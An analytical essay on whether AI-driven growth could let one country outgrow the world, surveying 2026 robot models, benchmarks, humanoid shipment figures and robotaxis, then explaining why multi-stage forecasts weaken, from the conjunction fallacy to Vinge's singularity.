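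A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks leaks would become much rarer once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets, no human spy could join the team, and AIs would be easier to keep quiet than a whole industry of people. This is a fair point about research, though it assumes the developer can trust its own AIs. Keeping research secret would also do little to stop people in other countries from copying robots they had already bought.

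Blocking all these channels would take a large government effort and lose American companies a lot of money. Forethought thinks the effort is most likely to come from an alliance that extends the current export controls on AI chips, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup. Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might then worry that 51% of them would leave the other 49% behind in the same way. A shared ideology or a strong central government could prevent such a split.

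Growth in output also doesn't guarantee military dominance. The notes to Forethought's podcast suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology. The comparison has some basis, because output has recently doubled about every 30 years, but much of that growth came from better technology. An economy that doubled by building more of the same machines would have twice as many drones, but the drones would be no better. Numbers matter in war, but a rival with nuclear weapons might still deter a country that had far more drones.

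A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the rest. Other countries could not win that energy back just by catching up in technology. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the energy. That would depend on how much it helps to arrive first.

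To outgrow the world, a single company would have to turn a monopoly on the best AI into physical capital before its rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. Forethought generously supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion and has nine months left. It would need to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At Davidson and Hadshar's starting speed of one doubling a year, that would take nine years. Forethought still thinks the company would probably fail, but added after publication that success is more plausible than it first thought, because the company's AI, having come out of a software explosion, might design machines that copy themselves much faster.

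## Robot trials and deployments: what machines do so far

The growth models mostly assume an AI that can control machines as well as people can, and no robot has reached that level yet. By late 2026, the best robots could follow written instructions in kitchens they had never seen and fold a shirt with unfamiliar arms about four times out of five.

How much such results mean depends on who produced them. A demonstration video shows that a robot succeeded at least once. A company's own trial gives a success rate, but on tasks the company chose. Independent tests are better evidence, but few exist. Sales figures show that customers want robots, but don't always show whether they want them for work.

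### From camera images to movements

Most robots that handle varied objects now run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how these models developed. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but separate software had to move the arm. A year later, Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the position and rotation of a robot's gripper as numbers. The result, RT-2, was the first VLA. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and issued only one to three commands a second, too slow for much of what hands do.

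Later VLAs are smaller and quicker. The start-up Physical Intelligence has built several, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one that works roughly like this:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including some from the last few seconds. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes all of this. It began as a version of Google's Gemma 3, so it could connect the word "fridge" with a picture of one before it saw any robot data.
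3. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a sequence of 50 movement commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the process starts again with new images.

Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so they revise their plans every third to half of a second.

Training teaches the model to imitate recorded movements by making them more probable given the images and instruction that went with them. A model trained only to imitate copies clumsy folds as readily as neat ones, so how well it folds depends heavily on the examples.

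### Where the examples come from

The most direct source of training data is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely while the system records everything. These recordings contain exactly what the model has to produce, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Videos of people doing chores are much more plentiful but don't include commands for a robot's joints. Robots can also practise in simulation, where attempts take little effort once somebody has modelled friction and weight accurately, or learn from their own attempts in the real world.

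Developers combine sources of training data in different ways. The DeepCybo team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) drew all the physical training data for its first stage from videos of people, then added robot recordings and simulated experience. The team reports that it performs on par with leading proprietary models across 28 benchmarks that test understanding of physical scenes. For movement, the team gives examples but no success rates.

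Physical Intelligence also trains on failures. Mixing good and bad recordings used to produce a model that averaged the two, so the company now labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which gives the robot a more precise target than words.

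### The companies' own trials

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up or wiping a spill. The model followed far more of the instructions than its two predecessors did.

In Physical Intelligence's most striking trial, a model folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had never collected laundry data with those arms, and most of its folding data came from smaller, lighter ones. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who were also new to folding with these arms. The model used a vertical grip, which suits the larger arms, instead of the tilted grip that operators use on the small ones.

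That is a real achievement, but the operators were working through an awkward machine, and anyone folding a shirt with their own hands would do better. The near-tie is also imprecise. With 50 attempts at a true success rate of 80%, for example, luck alone could easily move the result by 11 points either way.

π0.7 needed step-by-step coaching for longer jobs. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but could do it when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. This could be a cheap way to teach robots, since a coach needs no special equipment.

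The company reports that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The chance of completing a job falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If a job has six steps, each succeeds 80% of the time, and the robot can't recover from mistakes, it will complete the job 26% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the job 94% of the time. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what is "new" to a model whose training data contain so many scenes.

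Generalist, another American start-up, reported in August 2026 that its GEN-1.5 model could learn a task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. According to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026), the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or a wallet. Brief training on one to five minutes of data raised the average to 83%. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers showed the robot how to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it.

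Generalist calls its model's absolute performance modest. Each of the ten tasks takes only seconds, and a 59% success rate would be too low for warehouse work. But learning from a single example made large language models so adaptable, and robots could hardly do it before.

### Independent tests

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to make robot tests harder to game. Evaluators at seven universities each chose their own scene and task, ran two robot models one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded how far each got and which they preferred. They made 612 comparisons and, as a check, also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

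The blind comparisons ranked the models more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. Most company trials resemble the conventional test, so they may also be less accurate. RoboArena tested all seven models on the same type of arm, though, and its ranking can identify the best model even if all seven are poor. Three of the researchers also worked on π0.7, and a Physical Intelligence model came first, although blind testing makes favouritism difficult.

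Scores on harder tasks have been low. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested entries on 50 long household jobs in simulation. The winning entry, built on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark from an academic consortium, tests robots in simulation and on real hardware, with tasks such as storing an object in a safe or inserting tubes into a rack. A person steering the same robot provides the reference score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, briefly reached the top of the simulation ranking. Astra did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, and badly on those that need precision. Specialised robot models showed the opposite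 pattern. A different model could have ranked first if a few more of the 42 tasks had required precision.

Real-world testing is also slow. The start-up Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that rate, running 50 trials on each of 250 tasks would take almost four months, whereas a language model can answer 250 questions in parallel.

Hardly anyone outside the leading American robot companies has tested their best models. Physical Intelligence released an older model, π0.5, which outsiders can test. For the latest models from Generalist, Skild, Dyna, Figure and 1X, the public has to rely mostly on videos and blog posts. So nobody can say with much confidence which American robot model is best, or plot the progress of robots as the Epoch index does for language models.

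### Language models that control robots directly

The most surprising results of 2026 came from general-purpose models not built for robots. In July, Anthropic tested such models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a specialised vision-language-action model. OpenAI released Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Astra succeeded 95% of the time on a task that involved putting a block in a bowl, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

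Nvidia's researchers then tested Astra on 120 simulated handling tasks without extra robot training. Its success rate was 74.8%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 51.0%, although that score came from a separate evaluation. π0.5 scored 28.0% in Nvidia's own runs.

These results favour Binder's view that robotics would advance along with language models. Models seem to have gained the ability to control robots largely as a side effect of better general training.

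Speed and cost are the problem. Nvidia's 74.8% came from a version of Astra that ran in a continuous coding session and cost about $36 per successful task. A simpler version succeeded 66.3% of the time for about $2, but it took an average of 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models take milliseconds. At about $20 an hour, the manual wage in the growth models, $36 buys nearly two hours of human work and $2 buys six minutes, and few of the tasks would take a person that long.

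Some of this cost comes from the control software, not the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The original control software required a new AI response after each command. With software that let Astra send several commands at once and adjust their speed, it succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost fell from $164 to $13, which is still a lot for standing up three bottles. Such a large saving from better control software suggests that today's costs are a poor guide to next year's.

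According to the same article, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a test of nine language models in November 2026. Each model wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and were then tested in rearranged rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor, and like all nine models it earned full marks for walking around a warehouse. If it succeeded in all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the other 60.

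None of the nine models got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. They placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models lifted boxes by squeezing them between the robot's palms, without closing its fingers. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 points overall, while the original Astra, released less than three months earlier, scored 46, so models may soon get better at loading a dishwasher.

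### The data gap and the sense of touch

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have far too little training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable dataset exists for physical movement. He doubts that simulation, video or teleoperation will fill the gap soon. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, so that they can collect data as they work.

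Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of people and robots handling objects. It was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would take roughly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. A fleet of 100,000 robots that recorded all their work around the clock would reach it in one year. Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, also argues in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) that more robots in use means more data, which means better models.

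Hours of robot data are a crude measure, though, because variety matters too. Ai and colleagues retrained their model without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, then retrained it with a random fifth removed instead. Removing the varied data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more. Data from a hundred thousand robots that all carried the same boxes would therefore do little to close the gap.

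In another experiment, the same researchers trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry recordings, each with and without the labels for speed and quality. More data kept helping the models trained with labels, even as its average quality fell, but could make those trained without labels worse. So performance seems to improve with data under the right conditions. However, two experiments inside one company don't establish a scaling law, and nobody can yet predict how much data a robot would need to succeed 99.9% of the time.

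Goldberg's case has weakened somewhat, because robots now learn a lot from text and images. Astra needed no extra robot data to put a block in a bowl. π0.7's training data showed no robot doing the air fryer task it was tested on, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. His argument holds up better for precise work, where general-purpose models do worst.

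Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a different objection. In a September 2025 essay, he pointed out that a human hand contains about 17,000 touch sensors, which people rely on constantly when they handle things. Video doesn't record touch, so he concluded that training humanoids on videos of people won't make them dexterous, however much video is used.

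A good deal of evidence contradicts the strong version of this claim. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding arms have simple two-fingered grippers and learn mostly from cameras. Binder's example of amputees working with split hooks is also evidence against it, although they could feel the force through the rest of the arm and had a human brain to interpret it. Brooks may still be right about tasks such as finding a key in a pocket or tightening a screw that nobody can see. The humanoids' failure to grasp laundry is not decisive, because they were simulated and language models were writing their code.

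We think Brooks's objection rules out fewer jobs than he suggests, because factories can redesign tasks around a gripper, as they have for decades.

### Robots at work

Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Annual installations have been above 500,000 since 2021 but have barely grown. Most of these robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so they are evidence of automation but not of embodied AI. Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster.

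How many humanoids there are depends on who counts them. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) has those from Counterpoint, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) has those from IDC:

| Research firm | Humanoids shipped | Multiple of a year earlier | AgiBot | Unitree |
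|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 3.7 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | nearly 4 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 5.3 | over 8,600 | – |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots. The research firms probably differ on what counts as a humanoid. IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's but its figure for AgiBot is lower, so the gap can't be explained by one firm missing a fixed share of all sales. Still, all the counts imply that shipments doubled about every five or six months.

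That is faster than the one-year doublings in the growth models, but the two rates measure different things. People built these robots in ordinary factories, starting from almost none, and any successful new product grows quickly at first.

Humanoid makers shipped about 13,000 robots in 2025, by the consultancy Omdia's count, and Smart Analytics Global expects around 60,000 in 2026. If that forecast is right, humanoid shipments will grow in one year by about as much as American car sales did in five, from about 11,000 in 1903 to 63,500 in 1908. iPhone sales grew faster, from about 1.4 million in Apple's 2007 financial year to 11.6 million in the next. Solar power sustained its growth for two decades, with annual installations worldwide rising from about 1 gigawatt in 2004 to roughly 600 in 2024, an average increase of 38% a year.

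Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids in 2030, which would mean growth of about 70% a year from 2026. IDC expects over 750,000. Both forecasts imply faster growth than solar averaged over twenty years, but they cover only four years. Even 750,000 humanoids would be less than 1% of the number of motor vehicles made each year.

Humanoid robot prices are already below those used in the growth models' payback calculations. Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and its smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025, and the American company 1X priced its household robot at $20,000. But the basic G1 comes without dexterous hands, and the calculations are for a robot that does more work than a person, which no humanoid on sale does.

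Many buyers want the robots for entertainment, research or producing training data rather than for labour. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake these uses over the next five years, which implies that it had not done so by mid-2026. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, says that industrial and commercial uses already made up over 70% of shipments. The two may not disagree, because "commercial" could easily include entertainment, such as a robot dancing in a shopping centre.

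AgiBot's own examples range from entertainment to factory work. Over 300 of its robots perform and give tours at a theme park in southern China, and another 100 guide shoppers in stores of the British supermarket chain ASDA. At a tablet factory in Nanchang, its wheeled G2 robot tests finished tablets and keeps pace with the production line. The factory job is the most relevant to physical production, but it is in one of the most controlled settings a robot could work in.

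Some robots do paid work that used to be too varied for a machine. Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes for a laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra uses them to pack orders in warehouses (中村, 2026, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*). In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets other companies adapt its models by uploading recordings of their own tasks. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) calls this a first step towards "enabling end-to-end autonomy", which suggests that not all of its customers have reached full autonomy yet. Some early users had connection trouble, and customers still have to deal with failures themselves (中村, 2026).

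A robot in paid work may rely on a person who takes over remotely when it gets stuck. 1X, for instance, planned from the start to have its staff steer its household robot through chores it had not learned. Remote operation can be a sensible way to collect data, but it moves the labour elsewhere instead of replacing it. The useful figure is how many hours a robot works between interventions, but robot makers seldom publish it, and outsiders can't work it out from shipments or videos.

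### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis have the longest public record of any embodied AI. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by May 2025 it also carried passengers in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (Sexton, 2025, *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*). The Chinese company Baidu said it was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

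By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Others can check much of the data because the company has to report crashes to the federal government. The distance is still too short to compare deaths. Driving in the United States causes about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only one or two in 127 million.

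Sexton uses self-driving cars to explain why robots may take longer than their demonstrations suggest. Ordinary driving is easy to learn, but unusual situations, such as an erratic driver or extreme weather, are fairly common over a car's lifetime. Developers spent years on these situations while people joked that the technology was always five years away.

He thinks humanoids will have an easier time because they are lighter and slower than cars, so a mistake will rarely kill anyone. That is fair for folding laundry but less so for carrying hot oil past a toddler. He doesn't mention that cars have the advantage of one job and only a few controls, while a household robot has dozens of joints and hundreds of jobs. Robots may therefore enter service earlier than robotaxis did, with lower reliability, and still take many years to handle a whole household.

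If robots spread the way driverless cars have, the claim that AI models will bring major change before robots do looks plausible. Waymo's driverless service started two years before ChatGPT, but it spread city by city and has changed less, while chatbots reached most of the world almost at once.

### Many makers or few

Two companies ship most humanoid robots. Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot had 43% of shipments in the first half of 2026, Unitree 31%, and the next three companies 12% together. That makes the industry about as concentrated as one with 3.4 equal-sized makers. Omdia's figures for 2025 give about 3.7, but the two sources' counts differ too much for that gap to show a trend.

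Shipments are even more concentrated by country. Smart Analytics Global attributes 97% of them to Chinese makers, and Counterpoint's top five makers are all Chinese. IDC gives China only 78%, but probably means robots sold there rather than made there. Figure, Agility and Tesla, the best-known American makers, each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. American companies lead in language models, so different countries could lead the software and robot stages.

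But the companies that supply the AI may hold more power than those that ship the most robots. Physical Intelligence supplies its models to several robot companies, so a dozen makers could sell different robots that run the same AI, much as the four cloud companies rent out one developer's model.

OpenAI is betting that general-purpose models will fill that role. In autumn 2026, it dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. It had expected to base its robots on video models but found that Astra could control the robots directly. OpenAI calls the change a commitment to robotics, not a retreat, and says it is developing its own humanoid, which Altman hopes to show in 2027. At the time, it was also cutting side projects to save money, and its booth at a major robotics conference reportedly stood empty.

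If the bet pays off, whoever leads in language models will be more likely to lead in robots too. Two researchers quoted by unwire.hk give reasons to doubt this. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University says that robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a constant internet connection. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, says that robot companies have experience from real factories that AI laboratories may lack. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the experiment with varied data supports him. For the next few years, robots seem most likely to use a large model to plan and a small one to move the arm.

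### Huang's "ChatGPT moment"

In January 2025, Jensen Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. A year later, Nvidia's press release quoted him as saying it was here, but in the speech itself he said it was "nearly here", as Fortune noted.

Huang's announcement in January 2026 that the ChatGPT moment for robotics was "here" was wrong. The phrase "around the corner" can't be proved wrong because it gives no date. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months because anyone with a browser could use it. In the six months after Huang's announcement, the whole humanoid industry shipped roughly 20,000 to 30,000 robots, many of them to performers and researchers. Fortune pointed out that the technology behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before its release, and that turning it into a product ordinary people could use made the difference.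 As of December 2026, no robot had become a product of that kind.

The speech's "nearly here" holds up better, since robots that learn from one demonstration and language models that steer an arm without special training both arrived within nine months of it. Writing about GEN-1.5, 极客公园 said physical AI was approaching its GPT-3 moment. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, 29 months before ChatGPT. If robots followed the same schedule from August 2026, their ChatGPT moment would come around January 2029. There is no particular reason to expect the same schedule, because a chatbot needed only a website to reach its users, while every robot has to be manufactured.

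## Why forecasts weaken with each later stage

The guess that robots will have their ChatGPT moment in January 2029 depends on one analogy. A forecast of the world after robots have taken over the factories has to be right about how the rivalry between developers goes, when robots become useful, how fast they multiply and how governments respond. Such forecasts weaken for four reasons: probabilities multiply, errors in growth rates compound, old data stop applying, and people react. Better measurements would help a lot with the compounding errors but hardly at all with people's reactions.

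### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that several developers stay level until 2035. If they do, she gives 60% to robots transforming physical production by 2050. If both happen, she gives 50% to several independent states still sharing power that year. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

Each step is at least as likely as not, yet the story is nearly four times as likely to be false as true.

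Adding a stage to a forecast can't make it more probable, but people often miss this because detail makes a story more convincing. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the *conjunction rule* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In one experiment, they asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which violates the rule. The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, so the longer story is easier to imagine.

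Breaking the rule is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman found it among both experts and lay people, even when the same people judged both statements. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on this research, advises readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

People easily make this mistake with staged scenarios because each stage explains the next. Good AI models lead to clever robots, which lead to robot factories. The claim that robots will make most goods by 2050 must be at least as likely as the same claim with this story added, even though the story makes it sound more believable.

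Yudkowsky warns of the opposite error, the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

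The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was in the figures for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked in August, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher.

For example, suppose AI progress is either easy or hard, with equal odds, and each of three stages has a 90% chance if progress is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each stage on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying 60% three times gives 22%. But the chance of all three is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.3³, or 38%, because passing one stage is evidence that progress is easy. Passing the first raises the chance of the second to 75%, and passing both raises the chance of the third to 84%.

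In the staged scenario, the dependence between stages could also be negative. A fast software feedback loop would probably bring capable robots sooner, but it would also make the rivalry less likely to last. If the rivalry has lasted, the loop was probably slow, and the forecaster should expect robots later than she otherwise would. She therefore can't correct for dependence by raising the probabilities of all the later stages.

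The multiple-stage fallacy also includes ignoring other routes to the same end. Several states might share power in 2050 even if the rivalry lasts and the robots disappoint, or if one developer pulls ahead and then loses its lead. If our forecaster gives shared power a 75% chance in the first case and 20% whenever the rivalry fails, her total is

0.21 + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.75) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.48.

So 21% is her probability for one particular story, and 48% is her probability for the outcome.

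*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing many routes to an outcome can also mislead. If someone lists ten independent ways for a single developer to win and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If each has a 3% chance, it is only 26%. Few people can tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance by intuition, so a long enough list can make almost anything look likely.

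The conjunction rule is the right objection when someone gives a detailed sequence a high probability without giving each step a much higher one. The multiple-stage objection applies when someone lists steps to argue that an outcome is unlikely, but only if some of the steps are optional or the later probabilities aren't conditioned on success in the earlier ones.

When a scenario is already a chain of stages, multiplying their probabilities at least helps people find the step they disagree about. Yudkowsky's advice against ever doing this, which he calls "a doomed methodology", goes too far for such scenarios. A sensible precaution is to estimate the outcome directly as well and find out why the two figures differ.

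### Compounding errors

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put the doubling time of this length at about seven months over 2019–2025. More recent estimates are about four months, from the UK AI Security Institute in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and from Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). (The institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.)

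| Time from now | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold | 15 |
| 5 years | 32,768-fold | 380-fold | 86 |

Two forecasts that assume doubling times of four and seven months differ by a factor of 2^(t/4 − t/7) after t months, so the gap between them doubles about every nine months. An error about the starting point is much less serious because it doesn't grow. If today's models are half as capable as a forecaster thinks, her forecast will be too high by a factor of two both next year and in five years.

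Each doubling time may be correct for the period it covers. If progress has sped up, the four-month figure is the better guide to next year. But the trend could change again, so neither figure is very reliable for a five-year forecast.

The same disagreement looks smaller when people forecast dates. If AI can do 16-hour tasks today, it needs about seven doublings to reach tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That takes 28 months if task length doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven. Two people can therefore differ by less than two years about when AI will reach that milestone and by a factor of 86 about the length of task it will manage in five years.

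Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If useful robots have to wait for AI at the 2,000-hour level, and their number then doubles every year, those 21 months change the number of robots at any later date by a factor of 3.4. The forecast could also be wrong about the robots' doubling time, to which the growth models are very sensitive.

### When the old data stop applying

An accurate growth rate can also mislead when whatever produced it has changed. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about one such case on an email list for futurists, in a discussion collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

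Yudkowsky had imagined what would happen to computer speeds, which were then doubling about every two years, once computers did the research. Computers as clever as their human designers would need two years for the next doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the following doubling would take one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time computers would be infinitely fast. If the old trend simply continued, they would be four times as fast.

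Hanson replied that past doubling times hadn't behaved like this. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He also doubted that twice as many researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out other technologies and improvements in the quality of thought.

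Hanson's objection is a good argument against anything close to infinity. However, his evidence comes from a world in which people did all the research, and a new researcher took over twenty years to raise and train. It doesn't cover a laboratory that can copy its best researcher a million times overnight. Both men started with the same accurate trend, and no measurement from 1998 could have shown which of them was right about a world with automated research. Cunningham and colleagues still had few measurements to work with in 2026.

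The robot stage has its own version of the problem, since the payback calculations value a robot's work at today's wages.

### People react

In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, and very little went wrong. We can't tell from this outcome alone whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked.

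Forecasts about AI will have the same trouble. In the growth models, a country with a quarter of world output could gain a majority if it started doubling its output about 20 months before everyone else. A government that believed this of a rival would have good reason to copy the rival's robots early or stop selling it chip-making machines. The forecast would then fail partly because people had believed it. Belief can also make a forecast come true. A company that expects the race to have one winner may keep its methods secret, which makes a single winner more likely.

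Later stages are harder to forecast partly because people will have had more time to react, and more events to react to. Nobody knows, for instance, how voters would respond to mass unemployment among office workers, or whether they would then welcome robots into factories. A slow robot stage would be easier to model economically than a fast one, but it would give politicians more time to intervene in ways the model doesn't account for.

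Some writers claim to know how the reactions will turn out. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because the competitive advantage would be so great that a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Like Binder's argument about robot factories, this leaves open when somebody will go ahead, and the delay could matter a lot to who wins.

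Rivals can also react by hurrying. In 1998, Vinge sketched an arms race between two states that both think the first superintelligence will bring final victory. Each spies on the other with ever better technology, and in the last hours both take very large risks. Even the order of events in such a race would be hard to forecast.

### Vinge's limit on prediction

The same essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), contains the best-known argument that forecasting must eventually fail. Vinge predicted the creation of minds more intelligent than ours and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this point the Singularity, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

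Part of his argument is about speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would do this faster still and would apply that ability to creating even more intelligent minds. Changes could then arrive too quickly for anyone to collect data on them, an extreme case of compounding growth under changed conditions.

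The rest of Vinge's argument is about how superhuman minds might differ from ours in kind. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight, and he thought we might be in the dog's position. He expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to exchange thoughts in ways that speech can't match. If so, even the idea of a separate self, which people constantly use to predict one another, might not apply to them, and more data wouldn't solve that problem.

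Taken literally, the claim is too strong, and Vinge didn't hold to it consistently. In his 1993 essay, he describes several features of the world beyond the limit. He also says that people can influence how the change begins, which would be useless if nobody could foresee anything about the results. When critics pressed him in 1998, he settled for "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though he still leaned intuitively towards the stronger version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to the milder wording.

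In the 1998 discussion, the programmer Hal Finney disputed the comparison with animals. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, so it correctly treats people as a possible threat. Lice and ants have even lived off people throughout history. Humans might similarly predict the simple parts of a superhuman mind's behaviour without understanding its thoughts.

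That is true, but the simple parts may not matter most, just as a butterfly that can dodge a hand still has no way to foresee an insecticide.

### What physics and economics still allow

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most thorough attempt to forecast beyond Vinge's limit. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson assumed that ems become cheap and, usually, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applied standard theories from physics, economics and other fields to work out what would follow.

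Physics gives the firmest claims. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes Hanson's calculation that another million years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by 10 to the power of 3,000, which seems physically impossible. (At 3% a year the power would be nearly 13,000, so his figure is, if anything, too low.)

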